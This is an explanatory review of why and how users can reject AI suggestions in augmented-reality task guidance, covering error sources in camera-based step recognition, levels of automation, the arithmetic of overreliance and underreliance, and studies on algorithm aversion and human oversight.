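# Rejecting AI suggestions in augmented-reality guidance: design, reasons and evidence

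## How AR guidance works and how advice differs from automatic action

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated images, text or sound to what a person sees and hears of the real world. An AR guidance system uses it to take someone through a procedural task, a physical job with a sequence of steps, such as assembly, cooking, repair or surgery. The device may be a headset, glasses or a handheld screen. Early systems worked much like an electronic manual that the user paged through. Current ones have a camera and use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate what the user is doing and which instruction should come next. These estimates are sometimes wrong, but in most such systems the user still does the physical work and so can refuse a step.

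A technician wearing AI glasses is replacing the filter in a water pump. The technician has to switch off the pump, close the inlet valve, release the pressure, unscrew the filter housing, lift out the old cartridge, fit a new one with a new sealing ring, screw the housing back on, and open the valve again. When the pump stops, an arrow appears over the inlet valve with the words "Close this valve". The arrow is a world-anchored cue, which means it stays on the valve, or keeps pointing to it, as the technician's head moves. The instruction is a suggestion, meaning AI output that has no effect until the user acts on it. An arrow on the wrong valve doesn't affect the pump unless the technician turns that valve.

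### From camera to instruction

An AR system goes through several stages of processing between viewing the pump and displaying the arrow, and an error can enter at any of them. In *ARGUS*, Castelo, Rulff and colleagues (2023) describe one system in unusual detail. The system, TIM, is an assistant that their team at New York University built for Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset and tried out on recipes.

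AR guidance starts with the camera. TIM's headset sends a server colour video at up to 7.5 frames a second, along with depth images, the wearer's gaze direction and hand positions. The camera's field of view differs from the wearer's, and Castelo and colleagues found that objects the wearer could plainly see were often outside the frame. Newer systems sample video less often to save computing. In *RegulAR*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that checks a short batch of frames every five seconds, and they acknowledge that it may miss brief actions. In *Pro²Assist*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), the glasses take a pair of frames every second, or every half second while the head is turning quickly, because a turning head often means that the wearer is moving on to something else. Cameras cannot capture some facts, such as temperature (an example from Ye and colleagues)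 or the pressure inside a filter housing.

Next, software has to identify the objects in the picture. TIM's detector matches regions of the image against written descriptions, so the developers can limit it to the objects a procedure needs. In one session it labelled a bag of tortillas as a tortilla because its vocabulary had no separate entry for the bag. It also detected a cutting board where there was none and drew the outline around almost the whole view. At the pump, a similar error would be mistaking the spare cartridge on the floor for the one in the housing.

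Step recognition is the AI's estimate, from camera images, of which step the user is on. TIM first converts the video into pairs of a verb and a noun, such as "take toothpick", each with a probability. It then compares these with a table, computed from training recordings, of how likely each action is to occur in each step. The method resembles a hidden Markov model, a statistical technique that infers a hidden sequence (here, the steps) from noisy signs of it (the actions). If TIM fails to detect one action, it can miss a whole step. In the session that the team analysed, it never detected "move wrap", the action it needed to recognise the step of rolling up the tortilla, so it missed that step. The system also ignored any action below 70% confidence until an engineer lowered the threshold to 30%. This helped it recognise more steps, but a lower threshold can also produce more false detections.

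AR guidance can also mistake one action for another that looks similar. Xu and colleagues point out that tilting a cup to pour and lifting it again afterwards look much the same in a single image, as do placing a tea bag in a mug and leaving it to steep. Unscrewing a filter housing and screwing it back on would be just as hard to tell apart. Their system therefore gives its model the image along with a short text description of how each hand is moving, a list of completed steps, and a structured guide to the task. It marks a step as completed only when a new step dominates a window of recent predictions. A single wrong prediction therefore does little harm, though the system presumably takes slightly longer to respond when the user really has moved on.

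Once the system has estimated the current step, it needs a task model to choose what to tell the user. A task model represents the steps and how they depend on each other. In RegulAR, a language model turns written instructions into a graph. An action becomes available when all the steps that must precede it are complete and the action itself is not. At the pump, "unscrew the housing" would become available only after "release the pressure" is complete. If the camera shows the user doing something that is not yet available, the system infers that the user has skipped a step.

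The task model can be wrong about the task. Xu and colleagues' system retrieves its guide from WikiHow, a public collection of how-to articles. If it retrieved a guide to a slightly different pump, it would give fluent instructions for the wrong machine. The model can also fail to record what has already happened. Ye and colleagues compared RegulAR with an assistant that used the same AI model and camera images but had no graph. While one participant was making scrambled eggs, the assistant without the graph repeatedly suggested adding milk after the milk was already in, and the mixture ended up too diluted.

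Many recent systems go further and make proactive suggestions, meaning guidance that the user did not request. To do this, they have to estimate what the user wants as well as what the user is doing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed professional AR designers about this for *Satori*, and one gave the example of an assistant that recommends a taxi to someone who intends to walk.

The last stage is the overlay or the voice. Here the system decides where to put the arrow, when to display it and how prominent to make it. RegulAR makes its display more or less transparent according to an estimate of how far a mistake will affect the rest of the job. Each affected action $a$ gets a score $r_a$ between 0 and 1. The score is high if the action comes early in the task or many later actions depend on it, and if the error is a risky one. The system then combines the scores:

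$$I = 1 - \prod_a (1 - r_a)$$

Two affected actions with scores of 0.5 and 0.2 give a total of 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. Several small problems can therefore add up to a prominent warning, though the total never exceeds 1. If the system underestimates the risk, the user gets a correct warning that is too faint to notice. Some messages in Ye and colleagues' study also arrived too late to be useful, and six of the twelve participants remarked on delays.

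Errors early in this chain affect the later stages. Suppose the detector mistakes the spare cartridge for the one in the housing. Step recognition then marks "fit the new cartridge" as complete, the task model correctly selects refitting the housing as the next step given that input, and the overlay puts a sharp, steady arrow on the housing. Only the detector has failed, but the technician sees just the arrow, and its appearance doesn't show that the detection was wrong. Measured error rates vary widely between systems and tasks.

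### The DARPA programme

Castelo and colleagues trace the idea of AR assistance to a 1992 paper by Caudell and Mizell on heads-up displays for manual manufacturing. Much of the recent work on AI guidance grew out of Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its programme description, *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance*, DARPA presents the problem as one of workload, because mechanics must repair more types of machine and medics must perform more procedures. The agency wanted assistants that would learn a task from checklists, illustrated manuals and training videos, follow the user's work through a head-mounted camera and microphone, and respond with speech and graphics. It also wanted them to identify errors and take account of the user's expertise.

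NYU Tandon's *Tandon team wins $5 Million DARPA contract* (2021) announced New York University's $5 million contract to work on the program alongside eight other institutional teams. The teams began with recipes, which DARPA's *A New Generation of AI Assistants* (2023) presents as a proxy for unfamiliar tasks in general. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluated the prototypes independently, had the teams prepare for three recipes: tortilla pinwheels, pour-over coffee and a microwaved mug cake. Its evaluators then tested the systems for four weeks, deliberately doing the wrong step or doing the right one slightly badly, and in some tests they made the lighting difficult. Results on error recognition were mixed, and no error was caught by every system. The next round covered tourniquets, small engines and preflight checks in a Black Hawk helicopter.

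TIM was New York University's AR assistant, and ARGUS is the companion tool that lets developers inspect how it works. For every second of a session, ARGUS displays the objects, actions and steps that TIM detected, with the confidence level for each. NYU VIDA Lab's *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance* lists later systems, including Satori, which uses a language model for much of its reasoning, and ARTiST, which shortens instructions to suit an AR display. *Predictive Task Guidance with Artificial Intelligence in Augmented Reality* (Rheault, Arya and colleagues, 2024) describes another AR system, which predicts the task, the current step and any errors, and updates the instructions automatically.

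### Stages and levels of automation

The technician's glasses only give advice. If the inlet valve had a motor that the glasses could operate, the system could carry out an automated action, meaning one it performs itself, with or without a chance for the user to stop it. Since the 1970s, engineers have had a scale for the intermediate arrangements between pure advice and fully independent action.

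*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person on the surface and a remote-controlled underwater vehicle with mechanical arms that could do part of the work alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale in the form that most later writers use. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them down to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, at level 8 it acts and informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 it acts and informs the human only if it decides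 to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human altogether.

A single ladder fits AR guidance badly, because the glasses do some parts of the job entirely and other parts not at all. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing work into four stages, each with its own degree of automation:

1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision
4. carrying out the action

In the pump example, the camera and object detector belong to the first stage, step recognition to the second, choosing the next instruction to the third, and turning the valve to the fourth. The glasses automate the first two stages heavily and the third partly, and the technician does the fourth. FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's human factors guidance, defines automation as a system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. Working out the current step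 meets that definition even though the glasses don't turn the valve. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Here, the technician has to judge whether the displayed sequence is right instead of remembering it.

The table places five versions of the filter job on the ten-level scale. The levels refer to the last two stages, decision and action.

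| Version | What happens at the inlet valve | Level | If the technician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | The glasses label the valves and display the pressure | 1 | The valve stays open |
| One recommended step | An arrow appears with "Close this valve" | 4 | The valve stays open |
| Action after approval | A prompt offers to close the valve, and the motor starts on "yes" | 5 | The valve stays open |
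| Action unless vetoed | A ten-second countdown runs, then the motor starts | 6 | The valve closes |
| Action without asking | The motor starts, and a message may or may not follow | 7 to 10 | The valve closes |

The last column matters most for rejection. Up to level 5 there is a human in the loop, meaning the AI's output takes effect only after a person decides, so no response counts as a rejection. From level 6, no response counts as consent, and a technician who is looking away or has their hands full consents without knowing it. To veto an action, the technician must notice the countdown, judge the proposed action and respond before time runs out. With a recommendation, the technician can take as long as the job allows.

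Requiring approval should usually be safer than offering a veto, but users can start approving actions out of habit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a scale for software agents, names its levels after the user's role. At the "approver" level, the agent requests approval before consequential actions, and the paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question. At the "observer" level, the user has only an activity log and an emergency off switch. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers accept from AI, still includes a veto level, at which the AI decides and acts by default but the developer can veto it.

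A guidance system that never touches the pump still acts on its own display. TIM automatically determines whether a step is complete and whether to move on to the next, and Rheault and colleagues' system also updates its instructions automatically. On the ten-level scale, such a system may give advice about the valve at level 4 but advance its instructions at level 7. Satori, as Xu and colleagues describe it, also detects when a step seems complete, but it waits for the user's confirmation before delivering the next instruction. The technician may therefore want to reject either the instruction itself or the system's conclusion that the previous step is over.

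### When advice works like a command

On paper, a suggestion leaves the user free. How free depends on the rest of the design, and also on the workplace.

If the glasses display one step and no alternatives, the technician has nothing to compare it with. In Ye and colleagues' study, the assistant without a graph displayed only the current step, and it sometimes treated a harmless change of order as a mistake. In a candle-making task, it asked a user to melt the wax first, although securing the wick next was equally valid. RegulAR's display included completed actions and the recommended next ones, and the user could call up the whole graph. Both systems gave advice, as the scale defines it. But a novice who sees a single instruction cannot easily tell whether that step must come next or is one of several options, and will probably assume it must come next.

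An interface that locks steps in sequence also adds pressure to comply. Li and colleagues mention an earlier AR maintenance assistant in which the technician had to confirm each step, by touchpad or by voice, before going on to the next. The technician controls the pace but can only move forward by declaring the step done. If the glasses show an instruction to drain a tank that the pump does not have, and the designers have not added a "skip" or "not applicable" option, the technician can either abandon the guidance or confirm a step that never happened. The system would record that confirmation as compliance, even though the technician rejected the instruction.

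Guidance systems also produce detailed records of work that an employer could use to judge workers. A TIM session contains video, gaze, hand positions, predicted steps and suspected errors, and six minutes of cooking take up about 600 megabytes even without the three-dimensional scan of the room. Castelo and colleagues used these recordings for development, with an ethics board's approval and code numbers in place of names, but a company could keep the same data under an employee's name. An entry such as "step 3 skipped" would come from the same step recognition that may have caused the wrong suggestion, and the log would not distinguish a technician who had good reason to depart from the instructions from a careless one. RegulAR, for example, classifies any alternative way of performing an action as "modification", one of its four types of error. When a participant stirred eggs with a spoon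 instead of a fork, the system responded with a mild tip about aeration, which seems proportionate, but a monthly count of deviations would not show that the response was only a mild tip.

None of this moves the system up the ten-level scale, which describes the computer's actions but not how burdensome it is for the person to refuse.

### Forms of rejection and kinds of error

Rejection means not following a suggestion. The technician can ignore the arrow, dismiss it, correct the system ("that valve is already closed"), or switch off some or all of the guidance. One participant in Ye and colleagues' study lost trust in the voice guidance of the assistant without a graph and worked from the text instructions alone, in effect switching off part of the guidance. "Override" is a slightly broader term that covers both acting against a suggestion and stopping an automated action, such as stopping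 the motorised valve during its countdown.

These forms of rejection affect later guidance differently. Ignoring a suggestion leaves the system's record of the task unchanged, so the same wrong instruction may well return, as the one about the milk did. Dismissing it clears the view, but updates the record only if the designers made dismissal do so. A correction by voice, button or gesture can fix the record, but it takes some time and attention in the middle of a job that occupies both hands. Switching the guidance off ends the interruptions, but also any later warnings that might have been useful.

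Accepting or rejecting a suggestion can be right or wrong. Following a wrong automated suggestion is called overreliance, and the resulting mistake is a commission error. For example, a technician makes a commission error by closing the outlet valve because the arrow points to it, when the inlet valve is the one to close. The participant who kept adding milk made the same kind of error.

Underreliance is rejecting a correct suggestion in favour of something worse. For example, the glasses display a suggestion to fit a new sealing ring, but the technician reuses the old one and the housing leaks. A technician who fits an equally good ring of another make has also rejected the suggestion, but this isn't underreliance because the alternative is no worse.

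An omission error is a mistake that a person makes because the automation failed to flag something. For example, the glasses might normally warn the technician when the housing is still under pressure. If step recognition wrongly marks the pressure as released, no warning appears, and the technician, who has come to rely on one, unscrews the housing. If the same misreading had produced the instruction "Unscrew the housing now" and the technician had followed it, the mistake would have been a commission error. Ye and colleagues use "omission" differently, to mean any step that the user skips, whether or not automation contributed.

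Psychologists often explain both commission and omission errors by automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking. This bias is only one possible cause of overreliance. A technician may check carefully and still follow a wrong instruction because neither people nor cameras can see the pressure inside a closed housing. It is also unclear how far expertise protects against the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of systems in which users only had to agree or disagree with a recommendation, which it places at level 4, contradicted each other on whether domain experts showed automation bias.

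## Why users need to be able to reject guidance: the arguments and the arithmetic

Rejecting guidance can improve the work only if the user is sometimes right when the AI is wrong. AI error, the most familiar reason for allowing rejection, is therefore not sufficient. If a technician made exactly the same mistakes as the AR glasses, rejecting a suggestion would never correct anything and would sometimes spoil a step that the glasses had right.

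Two recent comparisons on text questions suggest how often the AI is wrong and people are right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from 420 online workers and from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model. The questions covered specialist knowledge, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority of raters was right on 49.9%. On only 8.9% of items was the model wrong and the raters right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found accuracies of 65.3% for the AI and 62.5% for committees of three people, with the people right and the AI wrong on about 13% of items. Rejecting the AI's answer in exactly these cases could therefore have raised accuracy by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points in these tests.

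### Information, harm and blame

A technician has information that a text rater does not. The valve handle may resist in a way that suggests a seized thread, the motor may smell of burning, or the technician's wrist may hurt. The plan may also have changed that morning, from replacing the filter to replacing the whole pump. A head-mounted camera can't see any of this. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) note that when people have important information that a forecasting algorithm lacks, letting them make large changes to its output may improve accuracy. They offer this as a caveat, because the participants and the algorithm in their experiments had the same data, so it applies better to the pump repair than to those experiments. The machine can also have the better information, for example if a sensor inside the housing measures a pressure that the technician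 can't feel.

Physical steps, such as cutting a pipe, are also harder to undo than edits to text on a screen, so the user needs a chance to refuse before acting. However, a technician who rejects a correct instruction, such as one to release the pressure, may also do something that can't be undone.

If a step goes wrong, the person doing the work is the most likely to be injured and probably also the most likely to be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a human who had little control over the automated system involved. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. One of the cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver was there to monitor the car and take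 over in an emergency, and Elish notes that this driver, rather than anyone further removed from the crash, faced possible criminal charges.

People often conclude that whoever is blamed for an error should have had control. That seems right, but a reject button can give users nominal control while making it easier to blame them. If a technician closes the wrong valve because an arrow pointed to it, the manufacturer can reply that the technician was free to dismiss the arrow. At least one court has rejected a similar defence. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a German ruling that held Google liable for false AI-generated search summaries. Google had argued that users knew not to trust AI information blindly, and the court replied that nothing had warned readers that the content was unreliable. The case concerned search results, so it is uncertain how courts would treat a mistaken arrow.

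Users are also entitled to refuse guidance even when it is correct, because the job and the body are theirs. A cook may want less salt than the recipe gives, and a patient doing guided exercises may want to stop because a movement hurts. This argument is strongest when the consequences fall on the person refusing. It is weaker for a surgeon, whose choices affect a patient, or for a technician whose pump supplies other people's drinking water. Even then, it supports a right to stop, though not always a right to carry on in some other way.

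### Whether control makes people more willing to use AI

Companies have a commercial reason to allow rejection, because people may refuse to use a system without it. Dietvorst and colleagues studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it does better than a person. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned more for better predictions. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

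In a second experiment, with 816 people online, even a little control made participants more willing to use the model. About 47% chose it when they couldn't change it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who forecast bicycle rentals, and again found that people were more willing to use a model they could adjust. Showing them how the model worked had no significant effect on that choice.

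People can be willing to use a system and still use it badly. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose to alter the forecasts as much as they liked were off by an average of 20.25 percentiles in the second round. Those who left the model alone were off by 18.20, and those who could change it by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.90. The participants picked their own method in that round, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, unlimited freedom seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat, although it was better than ignoring the model altogether (24.50). In Bohlen and colleagues' study, 68 of the 280 participants beat that study's model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions.

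People also don't normally start out averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice from algorithms than on advice from other people. It also points out that others often cite the original work on aversion too broadly, since that work concerned what happens after people see an algorithm err. Users of AR guidance will eventually see errors, so the acceptance argument applies to them, but more in the second month of use than on the first day. The argument also gives companies a reason to provide a *feeling* of control, which a button that changes very little might supply.

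### When rejection improves accuracy

We can write the accuracy argument as a formula. Let $p$ be the share of suggestions that are correct, $h$ the chance that the user rejects a wrong suggestion, and $f$ the chance that the user rejects a correct one. After rejecting a suggestion, the user has to do something else, which is correct with probability $s_w$ if the suggestion was wrong and $s_r$ if it was right.

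A correct suggestion leads to a correct step if the user follows it, which has probability $1-f$. It also does so if the user rejects it but does something equally good, which has probability $f s_r$. The technician who fits an equally good sealing ring of another make is an example. A wrong suggestion leads to a correct step only if the user both rejects it and finds the right alternative, which has probability $h s_w$. Overall accuracy is therefore:

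$$A = p(1 - f + f s_r) + (1-p)\,h\,s_w$$

A user who follows every suggestion has an accuracy of $p$. Subtracting $p$ from $A$ gives the effect of rejection:

$$A - p = (1-p)\,h\,s_w - p\,f\,(1-s_r)$$

The first term is the share of steps that the user gets right by rejecting wrong guidance, and the second is the share that the user gets wrong by rejecting correct guidance. Rejecting some guidance works better than always following it only when the first term is larger.

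Suppose the technician rejects half of the wrong suggestions ($h=0.5$) and one in twenty of the correct ones ($f=0.05$). After rejecting a wrong suggestion, the technician finds the right step 80% of the time ($s_w=0.8$), and after rejecting a correct one, 60% of the time ($s_r=0.6$). These numbers are invented, but not wildly pessimistic. The table gives the results for 1,000 suggestions.

| Per 1,000 suggestions | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
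|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 100 | 10 |
| Steps rescued by rejection | 40 | 4 |
| Steps spoiled by rejection | 18 | 19.8 |
| Correct steps if the user always follows | 900 | 990 |
| Correct steps if the user sometimes rejects | 922 | 974.2 |

The same technician's rejections raise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.922 with the less accurate AI, but lower it from 0.99 to about 0.974 with the more accurate one. The technician's judgement is the same in both cases, but the more accurate AI gives more correct suggestions to reject by mistake and far fewer wrong ones to catch. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, because most of the positive results are false alarms.

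The break-even point is

$$p^* = \frac{h\,s_w}{h\,s_w + f\,(1-s_r)}$$

which is 0.4/0.42, or about 95%, for this technician. Below that, rejection helps, and above it, rejection does harm. The formula leaves out the time spent on checking, and it assumes that $h$ stays the same as the AI improves. In practice people who rarely see an error probably check less, so the picture for a very accurate system could be somewhat worse than the table suggests.

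### When some mistakes cost more than others

Counting correct steps gives every mistake the same weight. At the pump, a user who follows a wrong instruction might unscrew a housing that is still under pressure, while a user who rejects a correct one might waste a few minutes on the wrong fitting.

Suppose a wrong step after a wrong suggestion does 20 units of harm, and a step spoiled by rejecting a correct suggestion does 1. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a technician who always follows it makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 suggestions, which do 200 units of harm. A technician who sometimes rejects suggestions still follows 5 of the 10 wrong ones and replaces another with a different wrong step. Those 6 mistakes do 120 units of harm, and the 19.8 steps spoiled by rejecting correct suggestions bring the total to 139.8. Counting one unit for every mistaken rejection, including the harmless ones,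 raises the total to 169.5, which is still below 200.

Rejection therefore lowers accuracy here but also reduces the overall harm from errors. With these numbers, it starts to reduce harm once following a wrong step is about five times as harmful as spoiling a correct one. If following a wrong step is twenty times as harmful, rejection is worth having until the AI is right about 99.75% of the time.

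This is probably the best practical argument for rejection in AR guidance, because it holds even when the AI is more accurate than its user. But the ratio of harm between the two kinds of mistake depends on the step. If the correct suggestion is "release the pressure", rejecting it may be the more harmful mistake. Suppose the ratio is reversed, with 20 units of harm for spoiling a correct step and 1 for a mistake after a wrong suggestion. Even with the AI that is right only 90% of the time, always following then causes 100 units of harm per 1,000 suggestions, compared with 420 for the technician who sometimes rejects.

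### How well people reject in experiments

Estimating $h$ and $f$ requires separate counts for correct and wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, point out that overall accuracy can't distinguish people who have become better at spotting errors from people who simply follow the AI more. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some participants could also see the AI's separate assessment of each source. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow the advice, although the researchers had designed the task so that agreement didn't predict whether the advice was correct. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions. A display like this lowers $f$ and $h$ together,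 so users spoil fewer correct steps but also catch fewer errors.

Published rejection rates can't always be put directly into the formula. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, measures acceptance only in cases where people would initially have disagreed with the advice. If a technician initially disagrees with 10% of correct suggestions and sticks to the original plan in half of those cases, the rejection rate among disagreements is 50%, but $f$ is only 5%.

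Xu, Dahmani and colleagues provide some of the most discouraging evidence on whether people can reject well. They took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and showed 46 lay participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The analysis covered 122 questions, of which the model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. When the model was correct, participants adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time. When it was wrong, they still did so 61.0% of the time. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one. (Adopters could be right at all presumably because there were two suggestions, and the second was sometimes correct.)

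In the formula, $h$ was about 0.39 and $s_w$ about 0.29, so people rejected a wrong suggestion and found the right answer only about one time in nine. The advantage of rejecters over adopters is also small, and it may partly reflect which people rejected suggestions and on which questions.

Participants with the model's help answered 38.3% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the model's 37.7%. They were right on about 19 of the 76 questions that the model got wrong (24.6%), but wrong on about 18 of the 46 that it got right (39.1%). Their accuracy was well above the 28.4% that people scored without help, but the significant improvement came on questions that the model got right. The gain on the others, from 19.3% to 24.6%, could have been chance.

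A technician who rejects an arrow could be right more than 29% of the time, because the questions were unusually hard and few of the participants can have been experts in the subjects. Physical tasks also often offer fewer alternatives. If a pump has two valves and the arrow points to the wrong one, rejecting it leaves only the right one. But if the wrong suggestion is a torque setting, knowing that it is wrong does little to identify the correct value. The gap between $h$ and $s_w$ matters because noticing an error and knowing what to do instead are different skills, and an interface that helps with one may do nothing for the other.

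Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also read through individual questions and concluded that whether a suggestion helped depended largely on how hard it was to check. A suggestion that pointed readers to the relevant part of a long text was easy to verify and often useful. On tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, people tended to accept a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, even though a careful person working alone could reach the answer. AR guidance also includes both easy and difficult checks. Checking the label on a valve takes a glance, but checking whether a sealing ring is seated properly may mean taking the housing off again.

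Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Later sections use AR experiments to check whether the same holds when people have a real object in front of them.

### The case for limiting rejection

Engineers sometimes have good reasons to stop people from overriding a machine. A safety interlock blocks a dangerous action until some condition holds, for example by preventing a housing from being unscrewed while it is under pressure. Interlocks exist because people who are stressed or in a hurry reject correct warnings.

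The classic example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which Elish describes in detail. After a blockage stopped the flow of cooling water, the reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started. A relief valve then jammed open and water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water in the system, so they overrode the automatic safety system and switched off the remaining pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted. One journalist later said that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had left the pumps alone.

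The operators had bad information, so the accident is not a decisive case against rejection. No gauge in the control room showed them directly how much cooling water the steam generator tank held. The automatic controls had that measurement, but the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the blocked filters. Elish objects that the press and the official inquiry nevertheless emphasised human error. The accident supports giving people the measurement, and it supports an interlock where the machine has better information than the person and a mistaken override could be catastrophic.

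An interlock can still leave users some ways to reject guidance. The technician can refuse to unscrew the housing, call a colleague or walk away, and the interlock only prevents unscrewing the housing while it is under pressure. For many dangerous steps, it seems a sensible compromise to let users stop at any time but restrict what they can do instead. This doesn't work where stopping is itself dangerous, such as halfway through applying a tourniquet.

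Less skilled users are a harder problem because they are the most likely to need guidance. Suppose a novice catches only 20% of wrong suggestions and then finds the right step 40% of the time. The novice also mistakenly rejects 5% of correct suggestions, like the technician above, but recovers from only 30% of those rejections. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the novice's rejections lower accuracy to about 87.7%. Rejecting suggestions helps this novice only if the AI is right less than about 70% of the time, so with most usable systems the novice would do better to follow every step. An expert who catches 80% of wrong suggestions, finds the right step 95% of the time, and rejects only 2% of correct suggestions (recovering from 90% of those rejections) would improve on an AI that was right 99% of the time.

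A company would do better to let novices pause and ask for help than to lock the guidance for them, because asking for help needs much less skill than choosing a different step. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, even the novice's rejections do more good than harm on average if following a wrong step is more than about four times as harmful as spoiling a correct one. The formula also leaves out that novices become experts partly by making their own decisions.

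Another objection is that effort spent on helping people reject errors might do more good if spent on preventing them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares people working with two older language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. On 12.3% of tasks with Llama and 8.6% with GPT-4o, people answered correctly alone but incorrectly with the AI. Almost all of the difference came from how often the advice was wrong (58% of items for Llama and 31% for GPT-4o) rather than how readily people followed it. A better step detector might therefore protect the technician more than a better reject button, though the technician may still need to reject guidance for reasons the detector can't pick up, such as wrist pain.

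Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes a more political objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many governments require a human to oversee decisions that an algorithm helps to make. Green argues that these rules assume people can do this well, while the evidence suggests they can't, because they miss errors and some of their overrides make decisions worse. Worse, human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and it shifts responsibility from the agency and the vendor to the person at the end of the process. Before an institution adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) attributes the failures to workload, since overseers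 have many cases to review and little time for each.

Green writes about government decisions, where an official reviewing a file may never meet the person it concerns, whereas a technician wearing AR glasses can see the pump and may be hurt by it. But the argument also applies to an employer who buys unreliable glasses and answers every complaint by saying that workers are free to ignore them. That freedom is of little use to a technician who has ninety seconds per step and no other manual. Green's argument is against treating the reject button as proof that the system is safe, and it doesn't justify removing the button.

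### A right to reject and the ability to reject well

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the right to reject guidance with the ability to reject it well. Users have the right if they may refuse a suggestion, the system lets them do so, and they don't suffer for reasonable refusals. They have the ability if most of the suggestions they refuse are wrong and they then do something better. The arguments from blame and from the user's own body support the right, whatever the numbers turn out to be. The accuracy argument depends on the ability, and therefore on $h$, $f$, $s_w$ and $s_r$.

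Designers can give users the right to reject guidance by adding an off switch, but the ability to reject it also requires time to check, access to the relevant measurements, enough training to know the alternatives, and some sign of how sure the AI is. A system that grants the right without supporting the ability puts its user in Elish's moral crumple zone. Users can also have the ability without the right. An experienced technician may know that the arrow is on the wrong valve but follow it because the screen won't advance otherwise or because the employer counts deviations.

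Sometimes the right way to reject a suggestion is to stop without choosing an alternative. A technician who says "I'm not sure, I'm stopping" gets no credit in the accuracy formula, but may have avoided a serious mistake. AI advice seems to make this response less common. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to withhold judgement when they had advice from an AI, even when the advice was wrong. Having money at stake made them more willing to withhold judgement and, in one experiment, made them ask for the AI's advice less often. A technician has more at stake than a quiz participant, so may be more willing to stop, but proactive guidance displays an answer before the technician has had time to consider whether they are sure.

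## Technical tests: how often AI guidance is wrong

Whether rejection helps depends partly on how often the guidance is right, but no single test measures that. At the pump, an instruction can be correct while its arrow points to the wrong valve, or both can be correct but appear after the technician has moved on. Researchers therefore score the parts separately. For step recognition, they compare the system's estimate of the current step with a human label. For mistake detection, they count the mistakes the system misses and the false alarms, where it flags correct work. They also score whether the instruction is correct, whether the overlay is in the right place, and how long the user has to wait. Scores range from over 90% to under 10%, and the lowest come from tests in which the system itself must determine when to give guidance.

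### Instructions and overlays

*Guided Reality* (Zhao, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes an iPad system that answers questions such as "How to change the air filter?" with a series of AR cues. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the steps, names the part the user has to handle, and chooses one of five types of cue: a highlight, a movement, a hand gesture, a tool or a timer. Another model, Gemini 2.5, finds the part in the camera image, and the software places the cue there in three dimensions.

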